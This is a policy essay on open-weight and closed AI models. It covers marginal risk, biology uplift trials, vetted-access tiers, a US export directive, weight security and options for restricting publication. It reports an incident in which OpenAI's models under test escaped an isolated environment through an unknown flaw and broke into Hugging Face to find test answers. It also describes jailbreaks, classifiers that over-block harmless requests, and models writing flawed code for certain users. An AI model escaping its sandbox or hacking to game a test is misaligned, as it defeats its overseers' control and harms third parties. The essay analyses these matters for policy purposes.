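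- *Biology, SecureBio's tests.* The retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.
- *Hacking.* Retraining barely helped, and o3 scored higher on every test. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles.

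They concluded that publishing the model might slightly increase biological capability without significantly advancing what was possible, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The study was unusually thorough, but its estimate of what gpt-oss adds could be too high or too low. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so those models' worst-case ability was higher than measured, and gpt-oss probably added less capability than the scores suggest. But OpenAI also used limited training data and simple software tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and OpenAI was judging its own product.

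Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large step, and they recommend considering absolute risk too. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed system ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A developer who repeated the comparison in late 2026 would use Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 as the baseline instead of DeepSeek R1, and could pass with a model far more capable than gpt-oss.

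### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The fifth step is to judge how easily defences can follow. This depends on the offence–defence balance, or how hard it is to attack compared with defending. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, as the two sides put in more effort, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later.

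A simplified calculation shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The attacker can exploit a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is then 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

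| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better models raise *p* for everyone, which makes the program less safe until each side finds about half the flaws, and safer after that. Defenders reach the bottom of the table only if they remove old flaws faster than programmers add new ones and also keep up with attackers. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws while the defender still finds 50%, the attacker has a 99.7% chance of having a usable one. A flaw also stays usable if the defender learns of it but never installs the fix.

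Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, consider when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. This depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and can use it, and on whether someone can find a solution and get it to everyone who needs it. Security researchers often publish software flaws because publication leads to fixes. Shevlane and Dafoe caution against simply adopting that practice for AI, since many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses that are much harder to fix than a software bug.

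Biology is the clearest example. A software company can send one fix to millions of computers, though some owners will be slow to install it, but nobody can update human immune systems that way. Britain authorised Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, almost eleven months after researchers had published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. The information used to create a bioweapon also serves to create an antidote or vaccine, as Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times, but defenders still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine.

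Some biological defences are software. Companies that make DNA to order can use it to screen orders for dangerous sequences, but AI design tools can disguise a sequence by rewriting it. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs, all recently patched to catch such disguises, on rewritten sequences cut into short pieces. Two programs reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. A patch can therefore help stop an attacker from obtaining dangerous DNA, but it can't help once someone has released a pathogen.

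A biological attack also requires equipment, materials and the practical skill to carry out delicate procedures, so a model that can answer exam questions about virology may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

### What the biology trial found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked on their own on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless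 virus as a stand-in.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The people with LLMs did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but only weak evidence that there was no benefit.

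Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants didn't have to obtain their own materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Many used the models poorly, and 40% of those with LLMs never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The trial included no experienced biologists, and its newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available during its last weeks.

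Predicting how much later models will help novices depends on knowing why these novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, better advice would help only a little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examines transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the trial. One task required participants to choose the right DNA fragments before assembling them, a choice they could make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with LLMs who requested materials, 27 used the wrong fragments in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Twelve of the remaining 29 succeeded.

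On the original count, 56 people had requested the right materials, so their success rate in the laboratory appeared to be 21%. Under the new count, it could be as high as 41%. People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the higher figure could overstate what the others would have achieved with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and expect that new trials could show a larger benefit. That is plausible, but better answers from models may not lead to better results for novices.

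Studies of computer-based tasks and studies of laboratory work can give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Nine in ten participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

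Researchers also disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, and that only expert judgement takes years. The cell-growing results support them, since more than half the novices succeeded without any LLM. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, so learning the separate skills quickly does not mean someone can complete the whole sequence.

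Automation could reduce the need for those skills. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. But people built and stocked the lab and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner also notes that its creators did not show that novices could do dangerous work with it.

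The trial of novices provides little evidence about specialised design tools, which mainly help people who already have expertise. Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that 16 virus genomes designed with AI had produced working viruses that kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Experts consulted earlier in the year for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) saw continued refinement in such tools but no fundamental shift.

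Forecasts, which are judgements rather than measurements, suggest that even a large increase in laboratory success would not increase the danger by the same factor. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.

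More trials would help, but they are slow. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The study took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year and letting companies rely on quicker tests in between, but only if a company can still strengthen a model's safeguards after a worrying result. That condition excludes models whose weights have been published.

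The timing is even worse for open-weight models. Hong and colleagues published their results almost eight months after the trial began. If open-weight models trail closed ones by the lags measured in 2026, one could match the tested closed models in general ability before the results of such a trial are published. A developer deciding whether to publish weights will therefore have to act on weaker evidence, and a government that waits for a decisive trial may get the results after the capability has spread.

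### Who can use the help

The main argument for wide access is that defenders outnumber attackers and have legitimate uses for the same tools. Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders have better access to their own systems, so they can use a model to search their code and monitor their networks for attacks. ChinaTalk's interview with Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested models for hacking ability, covers why AI has so far favoured defenders, through large-scale bug fixing and better network monitoring. It also covers how states could turn open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons.

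The defenders' record is hard to verify. Saxe says that no part of the American government, and no friendly government he knows of, tracks how adversaries are using AI, and that nobody can directly observe what ransomware gangs do with it. An absence of reported disasters may mean that defenders are winning or that attackers have been slow to adopt AI.

Legitimate users lose something when access is narrow. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), two researchers asked six models an ordinary question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, gave the best answers. One of the researchers, an expert in the subject, graded them at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One question and one grader can't establish which models are better, but the refusal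 shows how a safeguard can shut out people working on a defence. Vetting defenders before giving them access can also shut them out.

Access is only the first requirement, however. A large software company has engineers who can run a model over its code, check the reported flaws, and write and test fixes. A small hospital may have nobody even to install a fix that someone else has written. Suppose a model helps a supplier repair a flaw, and 900 of the supplier's 1,000 customers install the update within a month. An attacker can use the same model to work out the flaw from the update and attack the other 100, who may be worse off than if nobody had found it.

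Attackers have limited staff too, and the most skilled groups were dangerous before they had AI. But an attacker can choose the easiest target, while each defender has to protect its own systems. Wide access therefore helps defenders most where a few capable organisations can protect many others, as when a cloud provider fixes its service for every customer at once, and least where thousands of poorly staffed organisations must each protect themselves.

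Bodies that try to prevent the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons face the same shortage. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) lists ways AI could help them, such as checking export records for suspicious buyers or reviewing surveillance footage from nuclear plants. But three obstacles remain even when model weights are freely available: diplomats lack technical expertise, the International Atomic Energy Agency can't update its guidance as fast as the models improve, and companies have little incentive to build the tools.

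In biology, defenders also need laboratories and factories. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, meant partly to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines, has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. Money on that scale can pay for staff and experiments, which defenders still need after they download a model's weights.

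## Limiting who may use a closed model

As long as a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it decides who may use the model and for what, and it can change those rules later. These controls can give trusted defenders a capability months before most attackers have it. They also block a lot of honest work, and they protect very little once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model.

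### What a developer can control, and what it costs

With GPT-2, the only control was timing. OpenAI published the model in stages during 2019, from the smallest version in February to the full one in November, so that people could look for misuse in between. But each stage put another set of weights on the internet for good. In a 2022 paper, Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access" as an alternative. The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model at arm's length, through a service that limits what they can do and prevents them from modifying it. Developers of closed models now combine several controls of this kind:

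| Control | What it stops | What it costs legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Everyone outside the first group, for a while | Defenders outside the group wait as long as attackers do |
| Identity checks | Anonymous misuse, and banned users who return under a new name | Time and privacy |
| Tiers of vetted access | Use of the most dangerous functions without approval | Applications, waiting and restrictions on use |
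| Refusals and classifiers | Requests that look harmful | Harmless requests that look similar fail too |
| Monitoring | Repeated or large-scale misuse, usually after it has begun | The provider keeps records of confidential work |
| Account bans | A known misuser, until that person opens another account | A mistaken ban cuts off an honest user, perhaps in an emergency |
| Withdrawal | All use through the developer | Everyone loses the model at once |

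Refusals and classifiers affect the most people. A refusal comes from the model itself, which is trained to decline certain requests. A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and can block them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. A user who finds a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards, will then often reach only the harmless material in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

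A large margin blocks many honest users because attackers are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests about computer security comes from an attacker, and that a classifier blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 from attackers and about 10,000 from honest users. Security researchers suffer most, since their ordinary work looks like an attack. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding tool about the configuration options of Git, a common programming tool. The coding tool blocked the question and directed him to a form for requesting an exception.

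Some developers pass a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of blocking it, which is less disruptive if the user knows about it. When people used Fable 5 to build their own AI systems, Anthropic at first did this without telling them. After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible.

Monitoring can also strain a developer's relations with its customers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has "real costs" for those relations. A bank or hospital that looks for flaws in its own systems may not want another company to hold the results.

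### How OpenAI's Daybreak tiers work

Vetted access is meant to spare honest specialists these refusals without removing the safeguards for everyone. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, is a detailed example. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced its two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August. By November, the levels of access were as follows, according to OpenAI's help page for the programme:

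| Level | Who can have it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models, including the flagship Astra, with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several general models, for work such as analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking fixes |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with a few individual exceptions | Specialised hacking models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models including Astra, for work such as writing exploits and testing defences by attacking them |

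An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that prevents anyone from logging in with only a stolen password. OpenAI may still reject the application after considering the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen security more broadly. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the work they plan to do.

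Approval takes effect only when an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular people or projects. Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into a product for their own customers. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval, and programs that call it directly must connect from approved internet addresses.

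OpenAI compared the tiers on an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the previous specialised model. Blue makes little difference because it removes only the external safeguards, and Sol is still trained to refuse such requests.

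OpenAI designed the test, which measures willingness rather than skill. On the ExploitBench hacking test, Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard step limit. A malicious user could therefore still do harm with a Blue account, so the identity checks matter even for the lower tier.

Blue users also get less help with each new generation of models, because Astra, GPT-6.1-Sol and both GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for them. OpenAI says it is working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Blue users. For now, a vetted defender without Red access has to choose between a stronger model and an older one that refuses less.

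Such a programme helps by giving defenders time to find and fix flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that together let an attacker break out of one of its protective layers. Google issued a fix after OpenAI reported them. OpenAI also found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, and was still working with others to fix them when it announced the model. The head start therefore has to last long enough for defenders to fix flaws as well as find them.

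### The June 2026 export directive

The developer of a closed model can restrict who uses it, and so can others. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. According to Lawfare, Fable passed requests about hacking, chemistry, biology or distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8.

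On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) says that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, and that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly added to the alarm.

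Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor. Every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the marginal risk of the reported jailbreak was close to zero, because a foreign attacker could get the same result elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and also described the prompts as supporting defensive work. The government could still have had other evidence, or cared more about what the model might do after a better jailbreak.

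Defenders also lost access to the models. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors. Moussouris argued that removing the disputed ability would make the model less useful for defence, since defenders often need a demonstration of a flaw to understand and fix it.

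Access returned in steps. On 26 June, Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It kept the requirement for Fable until 30 June, when it lifted the controls on both models. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos returned first to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other partners in the US and abroad. DW reported that OpenAI had also initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

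To get there, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and faster reports of serious jailbreaks. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier made Fable less useful to programmers to block something that weaker models would do anyway.

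The episode also shows why identity checks must be set up before they are needed. A government can quickly write an order that distinguishes foreigners from citizens, but a company can apply it selectively only if it has already verified its users. Otherwise the company can comply only by withdrawing the model, the control that most burdens people the order doesn't target.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

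US export law covers sending controlled technology abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to foreign nationals in the United States. The Commerce Department treated a foreign national's use of a hosted model as either an export or a deemed export. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this unprecedented.

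The main difficulty is that using a closed model remotely may not count as a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users send a question and receive an answer without ever seeing the weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the responsible bureau of the Commerce Department explained that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also told companies that letting customers use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the bureau lacks that power now.

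Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation. If enough questions and answers can transfer much of a model's ability, then access to the model might amount to a slow release of the technology. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because someone could laboriously reconstruct much of its ability.

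Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop some other controlled item. This avoids the argument about release, because an answer clearly reaches the user. However, Commerce's letter required a licence for the models as a whole and did not identify any such item.

Commerce also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, to justify restrictions on foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Lifting the controls a week later did not settle whether the department could impose them again.

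A control on the weights themselves would have a stronger legal basis, since giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. The Biden administration wrote such a rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. A government that wants to restrict hosted access would do better to obtain clear legal powers beforehand than to rely on an emergency letter that a court may overturn.

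### How capabilities leak past the controls

Anyone who stole the weights could bypass every control described above. An incident in July 2026 gives reason to doubt how well even a leading developer can seal off its systems.

In an isolated environment, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, with their refusals reduced, could build exploits (OpenAI, 2026). The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with program packages. They used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

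The models were trying to get test answers rather than weights, but an intruder trying to steal weights would also have to find unknown flaws and move from machine to machine. OpenAI's isolation did not stop its own models from doing this. OpenAI then tightened its infrastructure controls, accepting that this would slow its research. Unlike most of the other controls, weight security mainly burdens the developer. It remains worthwhile as long as the closed model is ahead.

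Distillation is harder to prevent because it begins with ordinary use. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which allegedly broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3, but this does not settle whether it collected Claude's answers. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation within a long-running dispute over how to distinguish fraud from standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, so its complaint concerns how the companies obtained the outputs.

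If Anthropic's figures of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts are correct, each account averaged about 670 exchanges. A busy programmer could make that many, so a limit on each account would either miss the operation or block honest users. The provider has to look for patterns across accounts instead, or verify identities so strictly that opening thousands of false accounts becomes expensive. Strict verification would also inconvenience millions of legitimate users.

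Filters on a model's answers can still limit what rivals learn from them, as Fable's do for advanced hacking. A developer can therefore slow the spread of one dangerous skill even when it cannot keep rivals from copying the model's other abilities.

### The defenders whom vetting leaves out

The strictest controls are of little use if they block defenders while attackers use other models. Hugging Face faced this problem during the July attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms the widely reported story that it fell back on an open-weight model. The company's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first sent the records to leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable.

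The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model tested and ready on their own systems before an attack, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

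Others drew stronger conclusions from the incident. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open-source models are the fastest way to give every defender the same capabilities as attackers. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. Delangue's business depends on open models, and one incident can't show how often safeguards obstruct defence. But *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

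OpenAI replied by adding Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme and encouraging other defenders to apply. Daybreak Blue, launched three weeks later, explicitly covers incident response, so an approved company could now use it for similar work. Anthropic also has a verification programme. Guillaume Princen, who runs the company's international business, later said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", as Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports.

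These programmes help defenders who apply in advance, but a company that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for approval. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, argues in an article for the training organisation SANS that an exception process therefore can't replace an open-weight model that the security team has already tested. He is right about emergencies, but some organisations would be better served by getting approval in advance, since many cannot run a large model themselves.

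Vetting also favours organisations that are easy to vet. A known American infrastructure company could regain Mythos 5 in June, while its foreign counterparts had to wait. An independent researcher, however skilled, can apply for Daybreak Blue but normally not Red. Small organisations, which most need help, are the least likely to have someone with time to apply for access or administer it afterwards. Giving vetted access to the companies that maintain small organisations' systems would reach more of these organisations than asking each one to apply.

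### When the controls stop being worth their cost

Let *h* be the monthly harm that a control would prevent if attackers had no alternative, *s* the share of that harm they could still cause by switching to another model, and *c* the monthly burden on honest users. The control is worth keeping while *h*(1 − *s*) is greater than *c*. If *c* is a tenth of *h*, the control is worth keeping until attackers can cause 90% of the harm with other models. If *c* is half of *h*, the limit is 50%. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real control, but a classifier with fewer false alarms has a lower *c*, so it stays useful for longer.

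The share *s* rises sharply when somebody publishes an open-weight model that can do the same task, which for hacking has recently taken four to seven months. Some attackers will still not switch, because they don't know about the open model or don't make the effort, and blocking them has some value. But the control then mostly burdens honest users, because skilled attackers have strong reason to prefer a model that no provider can monitor, while many honest companies keep using closed services and have some of their requests refused.

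Lifting every restriction at once would be a mistake, because an open-weight model can match a closed one on some tasks and be far behind on others. In July, for example, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack on ExploitBench, although the leading closed models often did. Restrictions on that ability still withheld something that attackers could not download, unlike restrictions on finding simple flaws or reading the records of an attack.

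Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, partly follows this reasoning. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The same jailbreak would score lower on that criterion as open-weight models improve. Developers could review their refusals in the same way, by testing each strong new open-weight model on the tasks they block. If the model does a task well, they could remove the block for verified defenders immediately and for everyone else soon afterwards. Such a review in mid-June, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2, could have unblocked the analysis of attack records about a month before Hugging Face needed it.

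## Restricting the publication of model weights

A government can restrict the publication of weights most easily when the developer is in its own country. This limits what the United States and Europe can achieve, since most capable open-weight models now come from China. American and European governments can still test those models, govern what their own companies publish and host, and control the chips and services that foreign developers buy. But only the Chinese government can directly stop a Chinese company from publishing. Its draft export rules of October 2026 would probably let most releases go ahead under closer supervision.

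### Why the check has to come first

A developer that has been too lenient with a closed model can tighten the rules the next day. However, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall, monitor or update published copies of a model, and that users can remove its built-in refusals by retraining or jailbreaking it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went.

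A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later. Suppose developers want to publish 100 models, five of them dangerous, and a test flags four of the dangerous models and ten harmless ones. Withholding every flagged model stops four dangerous releases and delays ten harmless ones, which the developers can publish after further tests. The fifth dangerous model is published, and its release cannot be undone. Because withholding can be reversed and publication cannot, there is a strong argument for testing models before publishing their weights, but only while no equally capable model is already public.

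Governments and developers have seven main options, listed here from the mildest to the most severe:

| Option | Who can enforce it | If the developer is abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary delay | The developer | It makes its own choice |
| Testing before release | A government institute or outside evaluator, if the developer gives access | Testers can use the hosted version, or the weights once they are public |
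| Release only after a risk finding | A regulator with power to block a release | It works only if the developer wants to do business in the regulator's market |
| Liability for harm | Courts | Claimants may have to sue local hosts or users instead |
| Limits on hosting or government use | Regulators and purchasing agencies | It affects local hosts and agencies, but not private downloads |
| Export licensing | The government of the country where the developer works | Other governments can reach only the chips and services the developer buys from them |
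| Ban | Police, customs and courts | It can make local use illegal, but the model remains available elsewhere |

### Delay, testing and conditional release

Developers already delay publishing model weights for their own reasons. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July, according to Cheung and Wang. American and British government testers examined the model during those eleven days. A gap like this lets testers warn people, though few organisations could strengthen their defences that quickly.

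A company that voluntarily withholds model weights can also quickly change its policy. Webster notes that Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably for business reasons, but published the weights of its top model again with Qwen 3.8. A government that had counted on Alibaba to keep its best models closed would have been wrong within a few releases.

Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation, but not the power to block the release. The Trump administration has a voluntary review for new frontier models, but Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that American open-weight models are exempt. In August, the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing is most useful before an irreversible step such as publishing weights.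 Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that they should face the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones. Testing could be a burden for universities and small companies, but a review limited to models near the frontier would not affect most of them.

A test can prevent a release only if somebody has the power to act on the result. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators some of this power. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, notes that the Act is unusual in distinguishing open models from proprietary ones, and that it exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not extend this exemption to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations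 to have. Providers of those models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights, but they do not need a permit before release.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. On paper, the Act's stricter duties therefore apply to these models if their developers offer them in Europe. But while the EU can put pressure on a company that wants European customers, it has little power over one that only uploads model weights from Beijing. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) also found significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with hacking by open-weight models.

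A government could instead reward developers for accepting conditions. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting this protection on the condition that the laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

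The proposal would give American laboratories a reason to submit to outside evaluation, which the current exemption does not. But it would increase the number of strong models in circulation. An American release that only matched the best Chinese open-weight model would add little risk but give users little reason to switch. If it were much better, attackers could download a more capable model than any previously available to them. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that only a narrow range of models would be both competitive enough and safe enough to publish. An American model could still win users without being more capable if it were more secure or easier to trust.

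### Liability, hosting and government use

Liability lets the developer decide whether to publish the weights but makes it pay if the release causes harm. This works poorly for published weights. A victim would have to show which model the attacker used, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with the developer. If a release causes $1 billion of damage, but the chance that a court will trace the harm to the developer and collect the money is only 5%, the developer's expected cost is $50 million. A Chinese company with no assets abroad might expect to pay nothing.

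Some American proposals would therefore make local companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, which also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions are "on the table". Such proposals could affect many companies because the weights are public. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks can all offer the same Chinese model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

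Rules for hosts would make Chinese models harder to reach for anyone without suitable hardware, including some attackers. Skilled attackers could rent ordinary servers, at home or abroad, and install the model themselves, so for hacking, the rules would mainly stop less capable attackers. The rules would also affect many honest customers and be very costly for businesses. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* estimates that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to many models.

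Limits on government use are easier to defend because they protect the agency that uses the model rather than the people whom somebody else might attack with it. The Manhattan Institute describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. In earlier tests by the security company CrowdStrike, mentioning politically sensitive topics such as Tibet made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws.

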